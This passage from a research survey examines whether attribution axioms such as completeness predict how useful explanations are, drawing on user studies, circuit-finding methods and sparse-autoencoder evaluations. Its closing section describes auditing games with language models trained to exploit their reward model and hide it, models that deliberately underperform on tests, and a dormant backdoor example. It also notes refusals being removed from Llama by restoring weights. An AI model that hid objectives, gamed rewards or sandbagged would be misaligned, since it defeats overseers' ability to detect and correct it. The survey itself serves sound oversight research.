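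Gradient times input is a closer match for IG, and this comparison favours the axioms. IG did better on all three tasks, by 5.5, 3.8 and 1.9 points. But IG also averages the gradient over 80 points along a path, which removes noise. Comparing SmoothGrad with the plain gradient gives a rough idea of the effect of averaging alone, because both break completeness and sensitivity. SmoothGrad scored 8.4 points higher on the huskies and 0.2 higher on the leaves. Averaging could therefore explain IG's whole advantage on the huskies, though less plausibly on the leaves. A better test would compare IG with gradient times input averaged over noisy copies of the input.

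### Faithfulness metrics do not predict usefulness

Colin and colleagues also tested whether faithfulness metrics, which require no human participants, could identify the useful methods. One common metric, deletion, removes an image's highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the classifier's output falls. Deletion scores correlated weakly, and possibly negatively, with usefulness, and some of the least useful methods had among the best scores. Two other metrics, insertion and μFidelity, predicted usefulness no better. Six methods per task are too few to rule out a modest correlation, but the results give developers no reason to choose a method by these metrics.

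One possible reason is that a metric can give a map a high score for marking influential pixels even if nobody can see a pattern in them. Colin and colleagues found some support for this on the husky task, where simpler maps were more useful. They measured simplicity by how well a standard image format could compress the map.

Simplicity could not explain why every method failed on the foxes. Colin and colleagues favor the explanation that a map shows which regions the classifier uses but not what it detects there. Knowing that ears matter helps little if the two foxes' ears look alike. They used an automatic measure of visual similarity to compare the regions that each method highlighted in the two classes. The fox regions were more alike than most, with scores from 0.38 to 0.41. But IG's regions on the leaves also scored 0.41, and IG significantly helped people there, so similarity alone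 does not make a map useless.

### Judging whether the classifier is right

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) used a task closer to everyday supervision. The researchers showed 320 laypeople a picture with a classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some people also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label. Both methods break completeness and linearity. Others also saw either a map of the most prominent object, made by a program that ignores the classifier, or the three most similar training pictures with the predicted label.

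| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | Accuracy, everyday images (%) | Accuracy, dog breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Similar training pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On the everyday images, people did significantly better with similar training pictures than with Grad-CAM, and their results did not differ significantly among the three kinds of map. On the dog breeds, they did significantly worse with either extremal perturbation or similar pictures than with nothing extra. A map of a dog often covers a large part of its body without showing which detail identifies the breed.

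These figures come from a deliberately difficult mix that included pictures altered to fool the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for ordinary photographs in their natural proportions. For everyday labels, automatically accepting or rejecting each one by a confidence threshold was 80.8 per cent accurate. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8 per cent, and people with maps reached up to 88.8 per cent. But the map that does not depend on the classifier also produced a gain, so the improvement does not show that people learned how the classifier works. For ordinary dog photographs, the automatic rule was 81.1 per cent accurate, and only people shown similar training pictures did better, at 82.9 per cent.

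The study can't compare methods that satisfy completeness with methods that don't, because the researchers dropped IG, SHAP and the plain gradient after a pilot. They judged all three too noisy to be useful. The exact forms of IG and SHAP satisfy completeness and the plain gradient does not, so the axiom made no difference to that decision.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested three automatic scores. Unlike the faithfulness metrics, these measure how well a map overlaps with a box that a person has drawn around the object. Their correlation with people's accuracy was between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on everyday images, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in every other case. People often made the right decision even when the map missed the object.

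The results of a small follow-up with machine-learning researchers were consistent with the main study. Six researchers who saw similar training pictures averaged 76.7 per cent, compared with 68.0 per cent for five who saw Grad-CAM maps.

### Predicting and comparing models of text and tables

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked 32 students to predict two models' outputs before and after seeing explanations. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In half the tests, students studied examples with explanations and then predicted outputs for new cases. In the others, they saw a case with its explanation and predicted the model's output for an edited version.

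Across the two tests, LIME improved accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on the income model, with a 95 per cent margin of error of 8.8 points, and by 1.0 point on film reviews, with a margin of 9.6. LIME violates completeness and sensitivity, so its income result, like SmoothGrad's, is some evidence that a method can help without satisfying them. The evidence is fairly weak because the study compared five methods on two models, and the income result (p = 0.014) would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for ten comparisons.

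Colin and colleagues object that the students always worked without explanations first, so practice may have improved their later scores. Practice alone is unlikely to explain LIME's result, because scores in the other four conditions on the income model rose by only 0.3 to 5.3 points. The condition that combined LIME with three other explanations had the smallest gain, which suggests that additional information can cancel a benefit.

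One film review shows how local scores can fail. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. Replacing "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" changed the rating to negative. LIME had given each of the original three words a weight below 0.04 and the explanation a starting value of 0.91, so a reader could not tell from its scores that three replacements could reverse the prediction. After seeing explanations from the various methods, students predicted the change correctly in only 7 of 13 cases.

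That study did not include a Shapley method, but *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested SHAP with 796 online participants. Participants saw explanations of two models that predict Airbnb prices and chose which model they thought would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The test used New York listings, so the New York model was the right choice. A placebo group saw random feature scores in the same style of bar chart.

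People chose correctly 61.6 per cent of the time with SHAP and 54.8 per cent with the placebo. The gap was 3.1 points when the data had 19 features and 9.3 points when it had 27. The placebo group still scored 60.2 per cent in the 27-feature version. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people given the placebo chose the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, which was right for six of the ten listings in that version.

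Two simple regression models, which served as their own explanations, gave overall results of 50.9 and 54.2 per cent. SHAP satisfies completeness in its exact form, but its lead over them is not evidence for the axiom, because the groups saw different models as well as different explanations. The ranking also depended on the data, as both regression models did slightly better than SHAP with 19 features.

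### Fraud analysts at work

Laypeople may not use explanations the way professionals do. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) studied three professional fraud analysts who review an online retailer's doubtful transactions. The analysts first worked from the transaction data alone, then with a model's fraud score, and then with explanations of that score. Amarasinghe and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions.

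The explanations came from LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for decision trees. TreeInterpreter follows a transaction down each tree and credits the feature at each branch with the change in the average output. Suppose a tree flags a transaction only if A = 1 and B = 1, where A and B are independent and each equals 1 half the time. If the tree checks A first, the average for a flagged transaction rises from ¼ to ½ and then to 1, so A scores ¼ and B scores ½. A tree that checks B first computes the same function but reverses the scores. TreeInterpreter is therefore complete but violates symmetry and implementation invariance. The Shapley value is ⅜ for both features in both trees.

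In the table, revenue loss is the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would cost the retailer.

| Information shown | Axioms the method breaks | Accuracy, 2021 (%) | Seconds per decision, 2021 | Revenue loss, 2022 (%) | Seconds per decision, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | – | 62.0 | 59.5 | 9.5 | 79.2 |
| Data and score | – | 51.0 | 44.6 | 8.9 | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | Dummy and implementation invariance in some versions | 59.7 | 45.7 | 9.7 | 67.3 |
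| With TreeInterpreter | Symmetry, implementation invariance | 56.5 | 43.0 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| With LIME | Completeness, sensitivity | 58.6 | 50.3 | 11.6 | 57.7 |
| With random features | – | – | – | 9.0 | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | – | 9.7 | 62.2 |

In the 2021 study, accuracy fell when the analysts saw the score and partly recovered when they also saw explanations. But neither the recovery nor the differences in accuracy between the three methods were statistically significant. The sample was also artificial, because Jesus and colleagues had set the share of fraudulent transactions at half.

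Amarasinghe and colleagues used the true fraud rate of 15 per cent and let analysts refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague. They also weighted errors by cost, counting a wrongly blocked $100 purchase as an $80 loss and a fraudulent one let through as a $300 loss. In two placebo conditions, the analysts received random features or plainly irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in a transaction's timestamp.

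None of the three methods significantly reduced losses compared with the score alone, and as a group they made the analysts significantly slower. The analysts still felt better informed, and were sure of their decision 36 per cent of the time with LIME, compared with 24 per cent with the score alone. They rated the placebo explanations as poor, so they could tell sensible explanations from nonsense, but this didn't improve their decisions.

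The study was too small to rule out every effect. Each condition had 500 transactions, about 75 of them fraudulent. The analysts caught 49 per cent of the fraud with the score alone and 38 to 41 per cent with the three methods, a difference of seven or eight transactions. The order of the conditions may also matter, because TreeSHAP came first among the explanations and the placebos came last, by which time the analysts may have learned to ignore what they were shown.

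Of the three methods, only LIME breaks completeness. It had the highest losses, but that difference was not significant either. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), which used simulated users for the same fraud task, suggests that LIME might also do worse because it kept highlighting the same features, so its explanations did less to distinguish fraudulent transactions from legitimate ones. In Jesus and colleagues' data, LIME's most common feature appeared in 89.7 per cent of its explanations, compared with 45.3 per cent for TreeInterpreter. In the simulation, LIME also scored lowest on how well the highlighted features matched the analysts' ideas of fraud, at 2.05 against 2.15 for TreeSHAP and 2.21 for TreeInterpreter, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

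The analysts could not have benefited directly from completeness, because it constrains only the sum of all the feature scores, and they saw only the six largest out of more than a hundred.

### How data scientists read the charts

Data scientists use attribution methods to check models before anyone relies on them. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine an income model in which the researchers had planted or highlighted six common problems. For one problem, they had changed the age of 10 per cent of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Only 4 of the 11 noticed anything suspicious. One participant saw the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants identified 2.5 of the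 six problems and rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7.

Six participants used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and can display the curves directly. The other five used SHAP charts for a model made of many decision trees. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, people with the additive model answered questions about the charts more accurately and found the work less demanding. Both tools satisfy completeness, since their scores sum to the output relative to an average, so completeness can't explain this advantage. For an additive model, a feature's curve measured from its average is exactly its marginal Shapley value.

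Kaur and colleagues also gave some people charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and did not rate it significantly less ready for use. Several participants said they trusted a tool because it was popular and publicly available. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to approve a model with nonsensical explanations.

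In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 experts and novices. They also found that curiosity motivated the novices, while efficiency and caution guided the experts. The same explanation may therefore be more useful to one auditor than to another, whatever axioms the method satisfies.

### Choosing between methods that disagree

If two methods disagree about a model, an auditor has to decide which one to believe. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Twenty-four said that raw scores from different methods were not comparable, so they looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the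 prediction. The completeness axiom constrains the sum of the raw scores, but these practitioners mostly set those scores aside when comparing methods.

The researchers also measured disagreement directly. For a model that classifies news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the exact rank of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For photographs, the rankings from IG and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when each pixel was a feature, while those from LIME and Kernel SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when the features were larger patches of the image. Each pair contains one method that satisfies completeness in its exact form and one that breaks it, so a difference in axioms does not predict how much two methods will disagree.

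In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 academics and practitioners pairs of explanations for a model that predicts a criminal defendant's risk score, and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7.0 per cent of those that involved it. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory, its stability or how recently it was published. One person called IG "more rigorous" than SmoothGrad because of its paper and axioms. Almost as many reasons concerned whether the scores matched intuition, and in 23 per cent the participant said that LIME or SHAP suits tabular data.

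These choices show that axioms influence some practitioners. The study had no correct answers, so it can't show whether axioms lead to better choices. Preferring IG to SmoothGrad for its axioms would not have helped on Colin and colleagues' husky task, where SmoothGrad did slightly better. Intuition can also mislead an auditor. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, which could indicate bias. Someone who rejected those scores as implausible might discard evidence an auditor needs.

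Of the 14 people who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method. Five had no clear way to resolve the disagreements, and two suggested using a measure of faithfulness. Colin and colleagues' results give little reason to expect such a measure to identify the more useful method.

### Do these studies test the method or its presentation?

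A defender of the axioms could reply that the results of these studies depend as much on the display and the users' training and trust as on the method. Much of the evidence supports this. Reducing noise seems to matter more than completeness in the husky task, and Kaur and colleagues found that two tools differed in readability even though both satisfy completeness. The fraud analysts became more confident without making better decisions. Sarpong and Commey also warn that users can mistake an attribution for the effect of changing a feature.

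A heat map may not show whether its scores satisfy completeness, because colours that run from the map's lowest score to its highest hide the sum of the scores. A person who sees just the colours can benefit from the axiom only to the extent that satisfying it also changes the pattern of scores.

The reply is less convincing if it is meant to explain every disappointing result. Dinu and colleagues used the same style of chart for every explanation, and the fraud studies used one format for all three methods. The analysts were professionals and recognised the placebo explanations as poor. People who oversee models will always need some display, so a benefit that no display can convey is of little use to them.

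The choice of task may explain the fraud results better. Knowing why a model gave a transaction a high score does not tell an analyst whether the transaction is fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model relied on the same signals as the analysts, in which case even a perfect explanation would have added little. The husky task is closer to oversight because participants had to work out that the classifier relied on the background, and several methods helped them do so.

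A fairer test of completeness would use a task in which the total matters. For example, auditors could see a refused applicant's shortfall of 0.3 and a list of feature scores, then decide whether the listed features account for the whole shortfall. Half of the auditors would get scores that add up to the shortfall, and the rest would get scores that rank the features in the same order but don't add up to it. None of the studies described here used such a task.

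Another way to reduce the influence of display is to replace the human participant with an automated predictor. *ALMANACS* (2023) is a benchmark in which such a predictor uses explanations to predict a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions. The test questions differ systematically from those in the explained examples, so the predictor cannot succeed just by looking for similar cases. Colours and fatigue do not affect the predictor, but its success doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. If the language model usually answers correctly, a text that argues for the correct answer will improve the predictions, even if the method that produced it used no information about the model's internals.

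## Attribution inside language models

A language model can reach the same answer in different ways, and scores for the input words may not show which one it used. Researchers therefore also score the model's internal components. Most language models are transformers. Each transformer layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each word's information separately. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to a later one. A circuit is a small set of components or edges that accounts for how the model performs one task.

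### Replacing an activation

Activation patching measures a component's effect by experiment. Take the text "Mary and John visited a shop, and John handed the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". As a baseline, a researcher writes an altered version in which the second "John" becomes "Sally", so that "Mary" and "John" are equally reasonable completions. She runs the model on both versions and records each component's activation, the set of numbers it outputs. Then she runs the original again with one component's activation replaced by its value from the altered version. If the probability of "Mary" falls relative to "John", that component helped make "Mary" the more likely completion.

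Every component needs its own run, and GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, already has 32,491 edges, as Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) note in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass. If M measures the output, and a component's activation is z on the original text and z′ on the altered one, then

estimated effect = (z′ − z) × ∂M/∂z

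with the derivative taken at the original text. This is essentially gradient times input with a baseline, applied inside the model. The version for edges is called edge attribution patching (EAP).

### Where the gradient misses an effect

Attribution patching has the same weakness as gradient times input. For the earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), lowering an activation from 2 to 0 changes the output by −1, but attribution patching estimates an effect of 0 because the function is flat at 2.

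Integrating the gradient repairs this. Five evenly spaced steps already give −0.8, and more steps bring the estimate to −1.

Hanna and colleagues applied this idea to edges in EAP-IG, which usually takes five steps. EAP-IG can also measure the distance between the model's predictions before and after patching. Plain EAP cannot use this measure because the distance is at its minimum of zero on the original text, so its gradient there is zero for every edge.

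The axioms of IG motivated EAP-IG, but the method does not fully satisfy them. To save computation, it blends the two inputs instead of the activations and averages the gradients at the blended inputs. Suppose an input e rises from 0 to 1, a component computes z = e², and the metric is M = z². Replacing z = 1 with 0 changes M by −1. The gradient at the blended input α is 2α², which averages ⅔, so EAP-IG gives −⅔ even with infinitely many steps, which violates completeness. If M is instead z²/2 − z/3, EAP-IG gives 0 although the true effect is −⅙, which also violates sensitivity. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on a software toolkit for finding circuits, states that EAP-IG satisfies both axioms. That is true for a single activation if the method blends the activation itself, as a slower variant does.

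### How much integration improved the circuits

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks with GPT-2 small. They chose the highest-scoring edges as a circuit, replaced the activations on all other edges with their values from the altered text, and measured the circuit's faithfulness. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the whole model does on the altered text.

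The gains varied by task:

- On making verbs agree with their subjects, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed the connection from the input to the first MLP. EAP-IG found it.
- On naming a word's category, such as gems for diamonds, one version of EAP-IG was fully faithful with 2,000 edges, and EAP was about halfway there.
- On matching capitals to countries, EAP-IG led by at least 0.2, and on completing a range of years it led by about 0.1 for small circuits.
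- On the task with Mary and John, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

EAP-IG's scores correlated better with exact patching than EAP's did, but its errors were not consistently smaller. Its ranking of all the edges was less like the exact ranking than EAP's was. It did better mainly on the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which includes arithmetic and school science questions and models of up to 8 billion parameters. One of its metrics is the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, averaged over many circuit sizes, so lower is better. The researchers also trained a model to contain a known circuit and measured how well each method's scores separate the circuit's edges from the rest, where 0.5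 is chance and 1 is perfect. The distances in the table are averages over 11 combinations of model and task.

| Method | Gradient | Distance from full faithfulness | Recovery of the known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | None | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| EAP, average activation as baseline | At one point | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| EAP, altered text as baseline | At one point | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | Averaged over blended inputs | 0.07 | 0.71 |
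| EAP-IG, slower variant | Averaged over blended activations | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Whole components | At one point | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Whole components with IG | Averaged over a path | 0.32 | 0.62 |

With the altered text as baseline, EAP-IG came closer to full faithfulness than EAP in four of the 11 combinations, tied in four and did worse in three. It was also slightly worse at recovering the known circuit. Integration helped more consistently when the methods scored whole components, reducing the distance from full faithfulness in ten combinations. Changing EAP's baseline made a much larger difference than integrating its gradients, although the test used altered texts, which favours methods with that baseline.

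The slower variant, which comes closest to satisfying completeness, recovered the known circuit best. But it did much worse than plain EAP on Llama 3.1's science questions, where its distances were 0.30 and 0.37 and EAP's were 0.11 and 0.18. Exact patching, where it was feasible, was also unreliable. It was best for GPT-2 on the Mary-and-John task but had a distance of 0.49 for Qwen 2.5, where EAP-IG's was 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest they gave it too few examples, and that testing edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together.

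EAP-IG is the best example so far of an axiom-motivated change that improved results, but it improved faithfulness, which can be measured without a user or a fault to find. The closest thing to an oversight task was Hanna and colleagues' gender-bias test, which used GPT-2's tendency to continue "The nurse said that" with "she". The researchers already knew about this bias and chose the words that would reveal it. The known circuit provides an independent answer to check the method against, but finding it means locating a mechanism in a model that works as intended.

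### Improvements that owe nothing to the axioms

Other changes have improved circuits at least as much. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) corrects the gradient estimate with information about the model's curvature. On the year-range task with GPT-2, attribution patching found 70.1 per cent of the five attention heads that exact patching ranked highest, integrated gradients found 73.0 per cent, and the best version of the correction found 83.2 per cent. With Pythia-410M, the figures were 76.0, 80.0 and 80.4 per cent respectively.

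Noise is another obstacle. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark did well by combining several methods and removing components whose effects were unstable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that a component's measured importance varies between inputs even with exact patching. When a researcher selects the highest-scoring edges, small fluctuations can change the shape of the circuit.

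The largest gain came from optimising the task directly. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a score for each component. At each step, the method picks a random number k, mostly preserves the k highest-scoring components, mostly replaces the others with their altered-text values, and adjusts the scores to keep the model's original answer. It scored 5.6 on the benchmark's leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It outputs a ranking of components, so completeness does not constrain it, and Arora, Acharya and colleagues note that Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem does not apply. Bilodeau and colleagues had called for methods that optimise the task.

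Arora and colleagues point out weaknesses in that leaderboard's second score, the area under the faithfulness curve. It has no upper limit, gives most weight to large circuits, and is about 0.25 for a random order. Their method also trains on the same difference between answers that the score measures. They also removed refusals from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while keeping its capabilities, by restoring 1 per cent of its weights to their values before fine-tuning. An overseer could use such a method to locate a behaviour that training introduced.

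### Relevance rules for transformers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes a different approach to unreliable gradients. It is designed to preserve conservation, a form of completeness in which each layer's scores have the same total. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) showed that gradient times input does not conserve the total in transformers. One cause is the normalisation layers, which divide activations by their typical size. For example, the function x₁/√((x₁² + x₂²)/2) equals 0.85 at (3, 4), and doubling both features does not change its value. The gradient-times-input scores, 0.54 and −0.54, therefore sum to zero rather than 0.85.

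The proposed rule treats the divisor as a constant, which gives scores of 0.85 and 0. These scores add up to the output again, so the rule satisfies completeness. But it gives up sensitivity to do so, because x₂ scores 0 even though lowering x₂ alone to 0 would raise the output to 1.41.

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) added rules for attention. When the model multiplies two quantities, each receives half the relevance. This rule breaks implementation invariance, as You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* using the product of 2, 3 and 4. The scores are 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two numbers first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies the last two first. IG with a zero baseline gives each number 8 in either order.

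The rule violates two more axioms for the same reason. It gives the three numbers unequal scores even when they are equal, which violates symmetry. And x₄ + (x₁x₂)x₃ − x₁(x₂x₃) always equals x₄, but at the values above the rule gives x₁ a score of −6 and x₃ a score of 6, which violates dummy.

AttnLRP nevertheless did far better than IG in Achtibat and colleagues' tests. The first two columns of results below are faithfulness scores for Llama 2, based on how the output changes when the tester removes words in order of importance. The last two columns give the percentage of questions where the top-scoring word was part of the correct answer in the accompanying text.

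| Method | Axioms it breaks | Film reviews | Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions (%) | Flan-T5, questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Completeness, sensitivity | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56 | 60 |
| SmoothGrad | Completeness, sensitivity | 0.25 | −2.22 | 47 | 5 |
| IG | None in its exact form | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68 | 10 |
| AttnLRP | Implementation invariance, symmetry, dummy, sensitivity, sometimes completeness | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96 | 94 |

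IG beat gradient times input in three of the four tests, as the completeness and sensitivity axioms would suggest, but AttnLRP, which breaks the most axioms, did best in all four. A method that multiplies attention weights by gradients came close to AttnLRP on the questions, with 91 and 94 per cent. The question test has something close to a known correct attribution, but only if the model relied solely on the words of the answer.

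Strict conservation did not explain success either. AttnLRP's attention rule lets constant terms absorb part of the relevance, which the 2022 method avoids, yet AttnLRP did better in all four of these tests. You et al. found the reverse when they measured how well the scores match the effect of removing one word at a time. On short film reviews with BERT, the correlation was 0.52 for the 2022 method, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for IG.

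They also tested implementation invariance directly, using two digit-recognition networks that computed the same function but multiplied in a different order. IG's scores for the two networks matched perfectly, while AttnLRP's scores for one network had a correlation of 0.79 with its scores for the other. But IG's scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the effects of removing single pixels, so satisfying the axiom did not make them accurate by this measure.

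### Relevance patching

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) applied these rules to a model's internal components. Their method, relevance patching, keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. They measured how well each method's scores correlated with those from exact patching on 100 versions of the Mary-and-John task.

| Model | MLPs, gradient | MLPs, relevance | Attention, gradient | Attention, relevance |
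|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

Relevance patching greatly improved some estimates that had been almost useless, but it was least accurate on Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested. In a separate test on subject–verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M, it used one backward pass to find circuits about as faithful as those IG found with ten steps.

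In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that relevance patching beat IG in almost all settings on Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect circuits for subject–verb agreement. Their version of relevance patching halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations, which they prove conserves the total. Its advantage over IG is therefore compatible with completeness being useful, but harder to reconcile with implementation invariance being necessary, since IG satisfies that axiom for input features and relevance patching does not.

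### Should an explanation depend on the implementation?

Implementation invariance cannot apply in its original form to scores assigned to components, because two networks that compute the same function may not have matching components. Even exact activation patching describes a particular implementation.

A model that names the capital of the state containing Dallas might have memorised the answer, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. Arora, Wu and colleagues studied such questions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found small groups of neurons that represent the intermediate step, and changing those neurons changed the answer. Knowing the steps could help an overseer predict how the model will handle questions nobody has tried.

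A defender of the axiom can reply that functional equivalence covers every input, including rare triggers. If one network has a backdoor that changes even a single output and another does not, they compute different functions, and the axiom allows a method to give them different scores. Equivalent networks will behave identically in deployment. Overseers have good reason to look inside a model because they cannot test every input, but this does not mean that equivalent models need different explanations.

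The reply assumes that the weights stay fixed. Suppose a network computes x₁ + w × h(x), where h is a harmful behaviour and w is 0. Its output equals x₁ for every input, including triggers, but a small change to w during later training would switch the behaviour on. An overseer who lets customers fine-tune the model has good reason to distinguish this network from one that doesn't contain h.

This argument is a reason to examine the implementation, but it does little to justify how AttnLRP breaks the axiom. AttnLRP would assign no relevance to the dormant behaviour, because w × h(x) contributes nothing to the output. Its scores do depend on the order of multiplication, but that doesn't help an overseer. The better reason to tolerate the violation is that LRP's rules give more accurate scores in the tests above.

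### Shares of the computation

Researchers also treat completeness as a matter of degree. An attribution graph shows how an answer develops through learned features, which are meant to be easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. The features reproduce the model imperfectly, so the graph includes error nodes for what they miss. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines two scores for such graphs. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that comes from features or input words instead of error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of paths from input to output that run entirely through features.

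These scores differ from the completeness axiom. Error nodes can make the contributions add up however poor the features are, and the scores measure how little is left to those nodes. (Some papers on circuits use "completeness" for yet another quantity, the behaviour that survives when the circuit is removed, for which 0 is best.)

*CLT-Forge* (2026) reports typical values of about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. A graph with high values can still omit what an overseer is looking for. The missing 5 per cent could include the faulty step, and a graph of an ordinary prompt may not show what happens when a rare trigger appears.

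Many of the learned features come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are also used as auditing tools. An SAE rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its quality is usually measured by reconstruction error, the difference between the original activation and the rewritten one. Lower error does not always mean a more complete graph. In the work on turn-averaged SAEs, the version with the highest completeness and replacement scores had a slightly higher reconstruction error than a standard SAE (0.167 versus 0.162).

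Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with equal reconstruction error can also lose different information, as *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves. Suppose two inputs have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE reconstructs them as (0.8, 0) and (0, 1), and another as (1, 0) and (0, 0.8). Both have the same total error and use one feature per input, but they distort different coordinates. If only the first coordinate indicates deception, an overseer should prefer the second SAE, which preserves that coordinate, but she cannot identify it from the reconstruction error.

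Tests on practical tasks also suggest that better reconstruction does not always make an SAE more useful. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, treats a good trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity as necessary but not sufficient, because small gains do not necessarily improve performance on downstream tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) compared SAEs for two models applied to medical images, the specialised BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3. The SAEs reproduced 89 to 94 per cent of the variation in BiomedParse's activations and 65 to 84 per cent in DINOv3's. Yet the best DINOv3 SAE kept 93.0 per cent of the original performance at classifying anatomy, against 90.2 per cent for BiomedParse. SAEs for a model with random weights reproduced up to 91.5 per cent of the variation, but their features were of little use for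 classification.

Faithful reconstruction also does not make SAE features better than the model's raw activations. Mueller and colleagues tested ways to find and change the part of an activation that carries a particular concept, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question. In Gemma 2, on easy science questions, changing selected SAE features had the predicted effect 70 per cent of the time, averaged across layers, compared with 82 per cent for changing selected coordinates of the raw activation. On addition, the two were almost equal, at 32 and 33 per cent.

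A score from a later task improves on reconstruction error only if that score is reliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) checked several such scores on synthetic data with known features. Sparse probing, which tests whether a few SAE features are enough to predict a concept, tracked the SAEs' true quality reasonably well but did not distinguish between good SAEs. Another common score, TPP, did not correlate with true quality.

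## Audits of language models with hidden behaviours and tests of lie detection

A circuit can explain a behaviour that a researcher has already noticed, but the auditor of a new language model often doesn't know what to look for. Researchers recreate this situation in auditing games, where investigators look for a behaviour that another team has trained into the model. Because the organisers know what the behaviour is, they can measure a tool's uplift, which is the investigators' success rate with the tool minus their success rate without it.

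### From human teams to automated investigators

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game in which four human teams looked for a language model's hidden objective. The language model exploited the reward model, the program that scores its answers during training, and further training had taught it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) says they did so by inspecting features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). But SAEs were one of several techniques in the game, so the result doesn't measure how much they helped. In another 2025 game, investigators looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and could not identify them with black-box access alone.

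A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the model's hidden behaviour. Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore repeated the 2025 game on the same model with AI agents in place of the human teams. One model is still a narrow basis for judging a tool, so AuditBench uses 56 models.

### AuditBench

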